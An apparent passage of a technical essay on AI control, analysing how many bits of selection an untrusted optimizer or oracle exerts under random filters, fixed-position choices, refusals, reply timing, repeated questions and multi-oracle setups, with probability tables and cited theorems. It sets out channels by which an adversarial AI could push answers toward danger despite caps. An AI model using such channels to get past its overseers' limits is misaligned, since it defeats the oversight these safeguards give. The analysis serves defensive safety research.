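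In the running example, 16 of the 1,048,576 strings are dangerous. An optimizer that chooses between two random strings has a chance of just under 1 in 32,768 of giving a dangerous answer. If it instead sets the bit at a fixed position in one random string, the chance is at most 1 in 32,768. If it may flip any one bit or leave the string unchanged, it can reach each dangerous string from that string itself and from its 20 neighbors. At most 16 × 21 = 336 draws therefore lead to a dangerous answer, a chance of about 1 in 3,121. The count is exactly 336 if any two dangerous strings differ in at least three bits, because then no draw is within one flip of both. If the optimizer writes the two strings it chooses between, a dangerous answer is certain.

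### Why the same cap allows different results

Choosing between two random strings and setting the bit at a fixed position both offer two options and have the same cap, but in Gwern's example the first succeeds with probability 3/4 and the second with certainty. The probabilities differ because the two settings always differ in the bit that matters, while two random strings only sometimes do.

We can describe the fixed position as a choice between a random string and a copy of it with one digit flipped. Each of these, taken alone, is equally likely to be any string, so each is dangerous with probability b, the base rate. The same is true of each of two random strings. Let B be the probability that both options are dangerous and E the probability that exactly one is. Then

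b = B + E/2,

because when exactly one option is dangerous, it is equally likely to be either. The optimizer succeeds whenever at least one option is dangerous, so

chance of a dangerous answer = B + E = b + E/2.

The optimizer's gain is half of E, the probability that its choice makes a difference. For two random strings, E is 2b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. With a base rate of 1/2, E is 1/2, because the two strings agree on the decisive digit half the time and the choice then makes no difference. Two random strings of 20 digits differ in 10 places on average, and the optimizer has to accept all of these differences together. The chance that they differ in only one digit is 1 in 52,429. When the optimizer instead sets the digit at a fixed position, its two options always differ in exactly that digit, so E is 1 if the digit is decisive.

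The gap nearly disappears when dangerous strings are rare. Two random strings are then hardly ever both dangerous, so E is almost 2b, and choosing between them almost doubles the optimizer's chance of getting a dangerous one. Setting a bit at a fixed position can at most double that chance.

When half of all strings are dangerous, a one-bit cap still allows a dangerous string to be certain, because doubling a probability of 1/2 gives 1. Trevisan and Vadhan (2000), in *Extracting Randomness from Samplable Distributions*, note a general form of this problem. They describe random sources by their min-entropy, which Bun (2022), in *More on extractors, Nisan's PRG*, defines as the smallest value of log(1/P(x)) over all the strings the source can produce. A source of n digits with a min-entropy of n − 1 bits makes no string more than twice as likely as a uniform source would. But for any fixed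 rule that computes a digit from the string, some source of this kind makes the digit constant. We can construct one by drawing at random from the strings that share a digit value, choosing a value that the rule gives to at least half of all strings. So the cap alone can't protect the user against a property that half of all strings have, and in the case of two random strings, the protection comes from the way they were randomly drawn.

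### Was it far more than one bit?

The reply to Gwern was right that his optimizer has more control than one that chooses between two surviving strings, but it seems wrong about how much more. By the worst-case ratio, setting one decisive digit in an otherwise random plan takes exactly one bit of optimization.

The optimizer would have about the same control if Fischer's filter left seven random strings. With k random strings, the optimizer fails only if the decisive digit is safe in all of them, which has a probability of 1/2^k. Its chance of success is therefore 93.75% with four strings and 99.2% with seven. A choice among seven strings is 2.8 bits, which is more than one bit but not far more.

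The reply is closer to the truth if the optimizer could also choose which decision to change. In a plan with 1,000 binary decisions, it could flip any one of them or none, which is a choice among 1,001 options, or about 10 bits. If the optimizer also wrote the rest of the plan, the cap could be as high as 1,000 bits, even though a reviewer might identify only one questionable decision. In Gwern's scenario, the optimizer influences only one decision, and the position of that decision is fixed, so calling it one bit is fair.

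But neither the number of final options nor the worst-case ratio includes the benefit of knowing in advance which decision matters. Suppose that one of 20 digits is decisive and the optimizer controls one digit chosen at random. It gets the decisive one only 1 time in 20, so its overall chance of success is 52.5%. If the optimizer instead picks the position itself before the other digits are drawn at random, it succeeds every time. In both cases, it has two final options and the worst-case ratio is at most 2.

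What a position means also depends on how the strings encode plans. If someone numbers all possible plans in random order and the optimizer controls the last binary digit, it chooses between two unrelated plans, which is practically the same as choosing between two random strings. Setting one bit is powerful in Gwern's example because the digits correspond to separate decisions, so the optimizer can change one decision and keep the rest, which it can't do with a random filter.

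### How much one position can matter

A plan's safety may depend on many decisions together rather than on one, and a user might hope that each decision then matters very little. Mathematicians have studied how much each variable matters to a function with two possible values, and they call this the variable's influence.

Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, define the influence of a digit as the probability that the result is still undetermined after all the other digits are set at random. For a fixed position, this probability is E. They also define influence toward a particular result as the increase in that result's probability when someone can set the digit to bring it about. For a single digit, this increase is E/2, the optimizer's gain.

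*Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation* (Garban and Steif, 2011) gives examples in which influences vary widely. If one digit decides the result, it has an influence of 1 and the others have none. If the result depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd, every digit has an influence of 1, since flipping any of them changes the result. If the majority decides, each digit matters only when the others are evenly split, so its influence is of order 1/√n. With 21 digits, this is about 0.18, so an optimizer that controls one digit raises the chance of a dangerous result from 50% to 58.8%. Choosing between two random strings would raise it to 75%.

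However, the influences can't all be as small as we like. Suppose that half of all strings are dangerous, and write +1 for a dangerous string and −1 for a safe one. We can express this function as a weighted sum of parities. A parity looks at some set of digits and equals +1 if they include an even number of ones and −1 otherwise. The proof that some digit has more than an equal share of influence then takes three steps:

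1. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and the influence of a digit is the sum of the squared weights of all the parities that include it.
2. If we add up the influences of all the digits, we count each parity once for every digit in it. The total is therefore at least 1, and an equal share of that minimum is 1/n.
3. The total is exactly 1 only if all the weight is on parities of single digits. For a property with only two values, that means one digit decides everything and has an influence of 1. Otherwise the total is more than 1. Either way, in a string of two or more digits, some digit has an influence greater than 1/n.

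"More than an equal share" here means more than 1/n, not necessarily more than the other digits have. In the majority example, all 21 digits have the same influence, which is nearly four times 1/21.

Kahn and colleagues proved that some digit always has an influence of at least a constant times (log n)/n, so the largest influence exceeds the equal share by a factor that grows with the length of the string. Earlier improvements had reached only about 2/n and then 3/n. They prove this by assuming that every influence is smaller than their bound and deriving a contradiction. If every influence is that small, the total influence is small too, so much of the weight must be on parities of only a few digits. Flipping any given digit also rarely changes the result, so the function that records when it does is rarely different from zero. An inequality due to William Beckner implies that such a function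 can't have much of its weight on parities of only a few digits. Applying this to every digit contradicts the earlier conclusion about where the weight must be.

*KKL theorem for the influence of a set of variables* (2024) gives a generalization of the theorem in which the constant is 1/10. With that constant, the bound for a single digit exceeds 1/n only when log n is greater than 10, which requires more than a thousand digits. For shorter strings, the three steps above give the better guarantee.

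Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial had already found a function that shows the theorem can't be improved by more than a constant factor. A version of it has 7,100 decisions in 710 groups of ten, and the plan is dangerous if all ten decisions in at least one group go wrong. About half of all random plans are dangerous. A decision matters only if the other nine in its group have gone wrong and no other group has failed completely. The probability of this is about 1 in 1,024, which is about seven times the equal share of 1 in 7,100, but an optimizer that controls one decision raises the chance of danger by only 0.05 percentage points.

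### Dangers that are easy to check

If someone can recognize danger after reading only a few digits of the plan, at least one digit has to matter more. O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005), in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*, consider an inspector who reads one digit at a time and can choose the next digit based on those already read. If half of all strings are dangerous and the inspector always gets the right answer after reading at most d digits, some digit has an influence of at least 1/d, however long the string is.

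Gwern's example is the extreme case, because the inspector has to read only one decision. In a less extreme case, the first four of 20 digits name one of the other sixteen, and the string is dangerous if the named digit is a 1. The inspector needs to read five digits, so some digit must have an influence of at least 1/5. Each of the first four has an influence of 1/2, because flipping it sends the inspector to another random digit. Each of the other sixteen has an influence of 1/16.

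The same bound holds for the average number of digits read. In the plan with 710 groups, an inspector can leave a group as soon as one decision in it has gone right, and can stop after finding a group in which every decision has gone wrong. The inspector therefore reads about 1,024 digits on average. The theorem then guarantees that at least one decision has an influence of about 1 in 1,024 or more, and in this plan every decision has an influence of about 1 in 1,024.

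A user might therefore prefer dangers that are easy to check, but the optimizer gains more from controlling the decision that matters most. This is a serious dilemma only if the user doesn't know what to check. In Gwern's example, the user would have to read only one decision but doesn't know which, because the decisive one looks unimportant.

Even when dangerous strings are rare, at least one position has a large influence relative to their base rate. If a fraction t of all strings has some property, the total influence of the positions is at least 2t log₂(1/t), according to an inequality quoted by Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai (2024). With 16 dangerous strings of 20 digits, t is 1/65,536 and the total is at least 1/2,048, so some digit must have an influence of at least 1/40,960. An optimizer that controls that digit can reach a dangerous string with a probability of at least 1 in 36,409. The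 upper limit is 1 in 32,768, twice the base rate, so at least one position always gives the optimizer most of the possible increase.

### Choosing the position last

An optimizer that can flip any one digit is more powerful than one restricted to a fixed position, because it can see the whole string before choosing which digit to change. In the plan with 710 groups, it succeeds if any group has at least nine decisions that went wrong, which happens 99.95% of the time. It changes at most one decision, but it chooses among 7,101 options, or 12.8 bits.

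The following table compares the chance of a dangerous string for several kinds of danger. The fixed position is always the best one for the optimizer. In the last row, any two dangerous strings differ in at least three digits.

| The string is dangerous if | Random string | Two random strings | Fixed position | Free flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one particular digit is a 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
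| four digits name another that is a 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| most of its 21 digits are ones | 50% | 75% | 58.8% | 66.8% |
| at least one of 710 groups is all ones | 50.03% | 75.03% | 50.08% | 99.95% |
| it is one of 16 among 1,048,576 | 1 in 65,536 | just under 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 3,121 |

The majority row shows that a higher cap doesn't always mean more danger. A free flip there gives the optimizer 22 options, but it helps the optimizer less than a choice between two random strings, because all 22 options are nearly the same string.

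At the other extreme, a free flip can reach its cap. For strings of 1,023 digits, an error-correcting code can contain just 1 string in 1,024 and still have every other string exactly one flip away from a string in the code. If the strings in the code are the dangerous ones, a random string is dangerous less than 0.1% of the time. Choosing between two random strings, or setting the digit at a fixed position, raises this to about 0.2%. With a free flip, the optimizer can always produce a dangerous string.

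Cryptographers have studied the same difference in collective coin-flipping, where n players broadcast messages to agree on a random digit and an adversary controls some of the players. *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (Goldwasser, Tauman Kalai and Park, 2015) distinguishes a static adversary, which chooses its players before the protocol begins, from a strongly adaptive one, which sees every message the honest players are about to send in a round before deciding which to replace. A fixed position corresponds to a static adversary with one player, provided that player speaks last, and a free flip corresponds to a strongly adaptive adversary that can replace one message.

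Goldwasser and colleagues point out that almost all coin-flipping protocols with several rounds begin by electing a leader, whose own coin toss becomes the result. This can work well against a static adversary, which probably doesn't control the leader, but it fails against one that can wait for the election and then take over the winner. The string whose first four digits give the position of the decisive digit has the same weakness.

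The difference persists when the adversary controls many players. According to Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, some protocols withstand a static adversary that controls any fixed proportion of the players below one half. They proved that, ignoring factors that grow only as powers of log n, no protocol withstands an adversary that controls more than about √n of the n players if it can choose them while the protocol runs. Simple majority voting withstands about that number, so it is close to the best possible defence against such an adversary.

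Majority voting also shows how inefficiently an optimizer can use its bits. Suppose a plan has 10,001 decisions and is dangerous if most of them go wrong. An optimizer that controls 101 decisions chosen in advance can apply at most 101 bits, and it makes the plan dangerous about 84.5% of the time. If it can instead see the whole plan and then change any 101 decisions, it succeeds about 98% of the time. But if it only chooses among seven random plans, it succeeds 99.2% of the time with just 2.8 bits.

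The adversary in Haitner and Karidi-Heller's theorem can force one of the two results, but it may not be able to choose which. Haitner and Karidi-Heller give an example that can be restated as a plan with 1,000 safeguards, each of which fails with probability 0.999. The plan is dangerous only if all the safeguards fail, which happens by chance about 37% of the time. An optimizer that controls 500 of them can raise that probability only to about 61%, but controlling a single safeguard is enough to guarantee safety. A plan in which any one safeguard can prevent the harm is therefore much harder to push toward danger than toward safety.

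### When the optimizer makes its choice

Even when the position of the optimizer's digit is fixed, it matters when the optimizer sets it. *On the Existence of Seedless Condensers* (2023) calls a source "non-oblivious" if an adversary sets its part of the string after seeing the random parts. If danger depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd, an optimizer that had to set its digit before chance drew the others would gain nothing. Going first would not hurt the optimizer if danger depended on a single digit.

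In the example with 16 dangerous strings, setting its digit first is as good for the optimizer as setting it last only if all 16 strings have the same digit in that position. If eight have a 0 there and eight have a 1, setting the digit first leaves the chance of a dangerous string at 1 in 65,536, while setting it last can double that chance.

The part of the answer left open may also be larger than one binary digit. A choice among eight options has a cap of 3 bits, and a blank paragraph could have a cap of thousands. *On the Existence of Seedless Condensers* describes how hard it is to design around such gaps without knowing where they are. Suppose a string has three blocks, two perfectly random and one that an adversary fills in last. If we don't know in advance which block is the adversary's, no fixed rule can reliably turn the three blocks into a nearly fair coin toss. The user of an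 untrusted optimizer can at least decide which part to leave open.

### What a claim of one bit has to specify

The danger from "one bit" of optimization depends on who drew the options, from what distribution, and who chose where they differ. For example, a user might ask for two plans and let the optimizer recommend one. If a trusted random process drew the plans independently from a reference distribution, the recommendation can at most double the chance of danger. If the optimizer wrote the plans, that limit doesn't apply, no matter who picks between them.

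A user might instead take a plan from a trusted source and leave one decision for the optimizer. The limit is again a doubling, but how close the optimizer comes to it depends on which decision is left open. The user should choose that decision without the optimizer's advice, preferably one where both options are known to be safe. If the optimizer can read the plan and then choose which decision to make, it has a free flip, and the limit rises with each decision in the plan.

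## When dangerous answers are common or questions are repeated

A guarantee that the optimizer can at most double the chance of danger is reassuring only if that chance is low to begin with. Most of the reassuring numbers so far depend on the assumptions that dangerous answers are rare among the acceptable ones and that the user asks a single question. Gwern and others disputed the first assumption in the discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer*, and the second fails whenever a user asks the optimizer another question.

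### From one in a million to one in two

Suppose again that chance draws two acceptable answers independently and the optimizer returns whichever it prefers. With a base rate of b, both answers are safe with probability (1 − b)², so the optimizer has a dangerous one to return with probability

1 − (1 − b)² = 2b − b².

The last column shows how many random answers the optimizer would need to choose from to have at least an even chance of finding a dangerous one.

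| Base rate | At least one of two is dangerous | Increase | Answers for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 in a million | about 693,000 |
| 1% | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 69 |
| 10% | 19% | 9 points | 7 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points | 1 |

The increase is b(1 − b), which is largest at a base rate of 50%. Gwern argued that when many ordinary options are unsafe, even slight malicious selection can cause a large absolute rise in failures, and the table supports this. Above 50%, the increase shrinks because there are fewer safe answers for the optimizer to avoid. At a base rate of 90%, the user's main problem is the base rate rather than the optimizer, since a random acceptable answer would be almost as likely to be unsafe.

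Restricting the optimizer's choice can't reduce the chance of a dangerous answer below the base rate, b. Fischer's random filter has a weaker guarantee because it must also leave at least one answer. Its limits on the chances of the two failures, a dangerous answer and no answer at all, add up to 2√b at best. At a base rate of one in a million, the user can hold each chance to one in a thousand. At 10%, the limits rise to about 32% each, and from 25% upward they add up to at least 100%, so they no longer guarantee any chance of getting a safe answer.

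### How rare is danger?

Fischer thinks answers are rarely dangerous by accident. An answer becomes dangerous when something chooses it to serve a goal the user doesn't share, and answers that serve such a goal very well are hard to find. One reader asked him about backdoors in AI-written software that work only in combination with a compiler bug and a hardware timing fault. Fischer expected these to be very rare among valid programs, which seems plausible. If a backdoor needs three independent coincidences, and a random valid program has a 1-in-1,000 chance of each, one valid program in a billion contains it.

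The general argument shows that dangerous answers are rare among all possible answers, but the limits require them to be rare among the acceptable ones. Suppose that 2^20 of the 2^60 strings of 60 binary digits are acceptable, and half of those are dangerous. Then only about one string in two trillion is both acceptable and dangerous, but the base rate among acceptable strings is 50%. This can happen whenever the features that make an answer acceptable also tend to make it dangerous.

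Gwern objects that an answer can be unsafe because of something it leaves out, and leaving something out takes no skill. In Gwern's example, a user asks dozens of times for a plan to run a large medical computing project. The plans all look much the same and contain nothing suspicious, but none of them sets a password on the databases, so outsiders can copy the contents. Nobody chose the plans for this flaw. Gwern adds that there are many orders of magnitude more ways to be insecure than secure.

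That doesn't settle the base rate, because some ways of writing a plan are much more probable than others. Suppose a plan needs 20 precautions and is unsafe if it omits any of them. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations of included and omitted precautions is safe. But if a competent planner remembers each precaution 99% of the time, independently, 82% of the plans are safe. (With 200 precautions, only 13% would be.)

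The number of ways to omit precautions matters for the basic version of Fischer's filter, which treats all acceptable answers alike. If every combination of precautions were equally common among the acceptable answers, all but one in a million would be dangerous. A user who worries about omissions should therefore weight the filter toward plans that competent people write, or use a quantilizer with those plans as its reference.

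Fischer mostly accepted Gwern's distinction, but thought it would still be extremely useful to eliminate deliberate harm by the optimizer. The user would then have to guard only against accidents and other people, which should be much easier than guarding against a superintelligent adversary. Gwern replied that the combined incentives of everyone else amount to such an adversary, so even a neutral optimizer is dangerous by default. Fischer agreed, and said his method didn't address that problem.

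The two seem to have different sets of answers in mind. Answers that only a deliberate search would find are probably rare, while answers with some exploitable flaw may be common. An adversarial optimizer can use either kind, so the relevant quantity is the share of acceptable answers that would serve its aim, whether or not they were designed to. Fischer's argument puts no limit on this share when a common mistake happens to be useful to the optimizer.

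Another commenter doubted that dangerous answers would be rare for tasks ambitious enough to change the course of the world, because most such tasks involve deploying extremely dangerous technology, but thought the method looked very useful for anything less ambitious. Fischer had already conceded that the method suits only modest goals, which most acceptable answers achieve without dangerous intermediate steps. He thinks all methods that stop short of full optimization share this limit. His example of an unsuitable request is asking the AI in charge of a paperclip factory for 10^30 paperclips. At a gram each, they would weigh more than 160 times as much as the Earth, so no acceptable answer could be safe.

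### Measuring a base rate

For a given task, the user could settle much of this dispute by drawing acceptable answers from a trusted source, examining each one far more carefully than usual, and counting the dangerous ones. A high base rate of dangerous answers would show up quickly. If 10% of acceptable answers were dangerous, 30 random ones would all be safe only about 4% of the time.

Establishing that the base rate is low requires examining many more answers. If n random answers are all safe, we can be 95% confident only that the base rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a figure of one in a million would take about three million safe answers. The examiners also have to recognize a dangerous answer when they see one, which may be impossible if the flaw is well hidden.

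Fischer also suggests asking the optimizer for dangerous answers and then discarding them. The user would start with a very strict filter and loosen it until such answers appeared. This should happen when m is close to the number of dangerous answers, so m gives an estimate of that number. The estimate is reliable only if the optimizer does its best to find dangerous answers.

Security flaws in AI-written code give some idea of how common harmful omissions can be. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 450 programming tasks whose specifications never mentioned security. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, but at most 25.1% both worked and withstood the test attacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures imply that 72% of the working programs were vulnerable. Adding one sentence asking for secure code reduced this to 47%.

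The results for different kinds of flaw also fit Gwern's point. The models did best at preventing memory errors, where the protection is part of writing the code well, and 34.3% of those programs both worked and were secure. They did worst where the protection was an unstated policy, such as which information to withhold, and only 0.7% of those programs met both conditions. But Wu and colleagues built their tasks from known vulnerabilities, so flaws may be much less common in ordinary programming tasks.

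Base rates also vary with the request and with what counts as one answer. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), attacks succeeded against 35% of working programs when the request didn't mention security, and 14% when it included security requirements. But the number of programs that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28, because fewer programs worked. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs in BaxBench, a set of web-application tasks.

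Code found in use seems to have fewer weaknesses when counted by file. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis that found detectable weaknesses in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-written files in public repositories. But a program usually has many files. If weaknesses occurred independently at that rate, 92% of programs with 20 files would have at least one.

All of these flaws arose without an adversary, at rates much closer to 50% than to one in a million. These rates support Gwern on ordinary security, but they are weaker evidence about answers that would serve one particular hidden goal, which may be far rarer than answers with an exploitable flaw.

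### Adding up the bits

Suppose the optimizer can give any of k replies to each of T questions. There are k^T possible series of replies, so its total choice is

log₂(k^T) = T log₂ k bits.

If the number of options varies, we add the logs for the separate questions.

A reader of *How to safely use an optimizer* pointed out that the optimizer can decline to answer any question, so even questions with only one acceptable answer add 1 bit each. Over 8,192 questions, that comes to a kilobyte. The timing of a reply can also add bits. If the user can tell which of 60 seconds a reply arrived in, timing adds at most 5.9 bits per question, though the user can remove them by always delivering replies after a fixed delay.

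The table shows the count for 100 yes-or-no questions under several rules. When the user can check an answer, only the correct one is acceptable.

| Rule | Possible series of replies | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer must say yes or no | 2^100 | 100 |
| It may also decline | 3^100 | 158.5 |
| The user can check 90 answers, and it may not decline | 2^10 | 10 |
| The user can check 90 answers, and it may decline | 2^90 × 3^10 | 105.8 |
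| The user can check all 100 answers and stops at the first refusal | 101 | 6.7 |

One hundred bits are enough to select any one of about 10^30 series of answers, or to spell any phrase of 21 letters. Checking 90 of the answers removes 90 bits, but letting the optimizer decline to answer adds back more than that. A stopping rule is much more effective. If the user can check every answer and stops at the first refusal, the optimizer can only choose when to refuse, if at all. If the user stops at the third refusal, it can choose among 166,751 series, which is 17.3 bits.

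How fast the danger grows with repeated questions depends on whether a single answer can do the harm. Suppose the base rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 65,536 for each question, and the optimizer has one bit of selection on each answer. The chance that at least one of 100 answers is dangerous is then at most 100 × 2/65,536, or about 1 in 328. The optimizer has 100 bits in total, but this limit is only 100 times the limit for one answer.

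If the harm comes from a combination of answers, the limit can double with every question. A particular series of 100 yes-or-no replies would come up by chance about once in 10^30 tries, but an optimizer that chooses every reply can produce it every time.

Allowing a system to return no answer adds to the number of bits without making a single reply more dangerous. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe a procedure that combines several AI models, some of which may be adversarial, and returns either an answer or nothing. They prove that the adversarial models have no more influence than someone who chooses between R random draws from the trustworthy models and returning nothing. That person has R + 1 options, or log₂(R + 1) bits, but the chance of a dangerous answer rises by at most a factor of R.

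With R = 1, a reply is therefore no more likely to be dangerous than a random draw from the trustworthy models, but the choice between replying and staying silent could provide 100 bits over 100 questions. Kalai and colleagues note that their limits apply to each question separately and that leaks can accumulate. Their guarantee also requires the trustworthy models to give unsafe answers at a rate far below 1/R.

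### Replies that shape the next question

Users usually choose their next question in light of the answers they already have. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied a similar problem in statistics, where researchers test one idea after another on the same data. If the earlier results total k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories, each leading to its own next test. Suppose each of these tests, if fixed in advance, would mislead the researchers with probability at most β. By the union bound, the test they actually reach misleads them with probability at most

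2^k β.

If β is one in a million, the limit is about 0.1% after ten yes-or-no results. After twenty it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

The factor of 2^k is there because the earlier results and the next test depend on the same data. A user who kept the same random filter for every question would have the same problem, since the earlier answers depend on what that filter lets through. Drawing a new filter after settling each question avoids this problem. Whatever the earlier answers were, the new filter keeps a dangerous answer with probability at most |D|/m, and the user can add up these limits over all the questions.

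A new filter doesn't help if dangerous answers to the question are common. Suppose there are 1,024 possible follow-up questions, and one of them has a 50% base rate of dangerous answers. A user who picked a follow-up at random would ask that one less than 0.1% of the time, but ten yes-or-no replies are enough to lead the user to it. Dangerous answers therefore have to be rare for every question the user might reach, unless the user fixes all the questions in advance.

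Earlier answers can also change the base rate for the same question. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested AI coding agents on identical tasks in two versions of the same projects, which differed in how secure the similar existing code was. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and lacked the flaw in question 91% of the time in the more secure version and 42% of the time in the less secure one.

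An agent's code becomes part of the project it works on next, so its successive answers aren't independent draws. Suppose the failure rate were 9% after a success and 58% after a failure. In the long run, about 18% of the agent's answers would fail, twice the rate after a success.

Even a small cap on each question can allow a large total over many questions. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, examines a proposed copyright safeguard that caps how much more likely a model is to produce any output than a model that never saw the protected work. Cohen proves that, for any cap above zero, a model can stay within the cap on every question and still let a user reconstruct all its training data by asking enough questions.

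A slightly biased coin shows how this is possible. A cap of 0.01 bits lets the probability of a "yes" rise from 50% to about 50.35%. Nobody could notice this in one reply, but a user can tell which way the coin is biased, with 99% confidence, after about 112,000 replies. By then the caps add up to about 1,120 bits, far more than the one bit the user has learned. That total was always a valid limit, so a user who wants to limit the whole exchange has to set a single budget for all the questions.

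### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose limiting the options directly. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, and their low-bandwidth oracle has to pick its answer from a list L of answers that the users know or strongly suspect to be safe. In the extreme case, these are just "yes" and "no". They also count a blank reply as a member of L, so it is included when the oracle's choice is measured as log₂|L| bits. A yes-or-no question with a blank option therefore allows log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

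For more general answers, the users can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. If the estimate is ten binary digits, the oracle can choose from 1,023 messages, including the empty one, which gives it just under 10 bits.

A low count doesn't make the answers on the list safe, but a short list gives users fewer chances to overlook a dangerous one. If each of 32 answers had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous without anyone noticing, the list would contain such an answer at most 3.2% of the time.

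Safe answers can also become dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine users who trust any message of up to five binary digits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The users could ask two oracles for five digits each. Each oracle chooses among 32 messages that the users consider safe, but together the oracles choose among 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, which nobody has checked. If each pair independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one pair was dangerous.

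Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying the first half of the answer, and settling the first oracle's reward, before asking for the second half. This works only for questions that divide into parts the users can check separately. Each oracle must also care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might choose a series of answers for their combined effect, and the users would have to count the whole series.

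The count also leaves out what happens when people act on an answer. Suppose the oracle has to name, from a list of companies, the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If investors believe the answer and buy the shares, they may make it come true. The oracle has then decided the result more than predicted it, even though it had no more options than it would for a question whose answer nobody could influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle gave no reply.

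## How large an effect one bit can have

An oracle that names one company from a list of 32 makes a 5-bit choice, whether investors then move a thousand dollars or a trillion. *Measuring Optimization Power* also shows that the number of bits doesn't determine the size of the effect, using the example of a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If you don't know how the switch is set and you force it to "saved", the second law of thermodynamics requires you to dump one bit of entropy somewhere, for instance by sending a photon of waste heat into space. Forcing a porch light switch would also take one bit.

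Yudkowsky explains that we care about the switch but not the photon. Optimizing means moving disorder out of the things we care about and into things we don't.

The switch counts as one bit of selection only if both settings were equally likely to begin with. Suppose instead that, without the optimizer, it would have ended up at "destroyed" only one time in a million. An optimizer that forces it to "destroyed" makes that outcome a million times more likely, which is about 20 bits by either the KL divergence or the worst-case ratio. The optimizer still has only 1 bit of choice, because it has two options. Capping the worst-case ratio at one bit would keep the chance of destruction at or below two in a million, but only limiting the optimizer to two options could still let it destroy the world.

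One reader pointed out that most of the optimization went into creating the switch. For example, a button might open a thousand doors at once. If each door had an independent 50% chance of being open, getting them all open would take 1,000 bits. Once someone has wired the doors to the button, whoever decides whether to press it supplies only 1 bit.

### What an observed bit can add

In 2023 Wentworth considered optimizers that observe something before they act, a case his theorem about distance doesn't cover. He conjectured that observing k bits lets a system exert at most k more bits of optimization.

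He borrowed his measure from communication engineering. An agent receives a goal G, a long string of random binary digits. It observes O and chooses an action A based on G and O. A and O together produce an outcome Y, perhaps with some randomness. The mutual information I(G;Y) is the number of bits by which seeing the outcome reduces our uncertainty about the goal. The agent's bits of optimization are the highest mutual information it can achieve with any strategy for choosing actions. Engineers call this the capacity of a channel, with the agent as the sender and someone who sees only the outcome as the receiver. An agent that can reliably produce any of eight outcomes has a capacity of 3 bits, so the measure is close to counting the agent's options.

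The conjecture was that

capacity with the observation − capacity without it ≤ H(O),

where H(O) is the entropy of the observation.

In Wentworth's simplest example, A, O and Y are single binary digits. O is a fair coin toss, and Y is 1 if A and O differ and 0 if they match (the "exclusive or" of the two). An agent that can't see O has no influence on Y, which is a fair coin toss whatever the agent does. An agent that sees O can choose A to make Y either 0 or 1. Observing one bit therefore raises the capacity from 0 bits to 1, the largest increase the conjecture allows.

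The conjecture is false. Suppose a channel can carry a message of a million bits, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the receiver gets only zeros. A sender who doesn't know the password guesses it with probability 2^-50, so the capacity is a million times 2^-50, or about a billionth of a bit. If the sender knows the password, the capacity is about a million bits, so observing 50 bits adds almost a million bits of capacity.

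The same calculation works for a sender who knows only part of the password.

| Password bits known | Chance of guessing the rest | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^-50 | about a billionth |
| 30 | 2^-20 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 2^-10 | 977 |
| 49 | 1/2 | 500,000 |
| 50 | certain | 1,000,000 |

The first 30 bits together add less than one bit of capacity, and the last one adds half a million.

### Is there a limit per bit?

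Each further bit of the password doubles the capacity. Readers disagreed about whether a single observed bit could do much more than that. One saw no reason to expect a limit at 2 times, 100 times or any other multiple. Another argued that an agent that can't observe O can always guess its value and act as if the guess were right. If O is a fair coin toss, the guess is right half the time, so the agent should manage about half of what it could do with the observation. Wentworth came to expect that one bit could at most roughly double the capacity, plus a small extra term to cover the exclusive-or example, where the capacity rises from zero.

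We can make the guessing argument precise with a theorem from Jafar's *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information*. The theorem is that giving the receiver k extra bits with each message raises the capacity by at most k bits. Let C be the capacity when the sender sees a fair coin toss O, and B the capacity when the sender doesn't.

1. For at least one value of O, the channel with O fixed at that value has a capacity of at least C.
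2. A sender who can't see O can always act as if O had that value, which is true half the time. A receiver who did see O would then get at least C/2 bits on average.
3. By Jafar's theorem, taking O away from the receiver costs at most 1 bit. So B is at least C/2 − 1, and C is at most 2B + 2.

Jafar had also answered Wentworth's original question, in 2005. In his example, a coin flip determines whether the channel transmits even-numbered or odd-numbered messages, and the channel erases the rest. With 2^21 possible messages, the capacity is 10.5 bits if the sender can't see the coin and just over 20 if it can. With 2^1001 messages, seeing the coin raises the capacity from 500.5 bits to about 1,000. Observing one bit can therefore add any number of bits to the capacity, but only if the capacity was already about that large without it.

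The observation also has to come in time. If a new coin toss decides what gets through each time, knowing every past toss doesn't help.

Jafar's sender gets a new bit with every message. *On the Capacity Advantage of a Single Bit* (Langberg and Effros, 2016) shows that a bit sent only once can also have a lasting effect. For example, a channel might have one of two error rates, chosen at random at the start and then fixed. If the receiver uses a single bit to tell the sender which rate it is, the sender can use a suitable code from then on.

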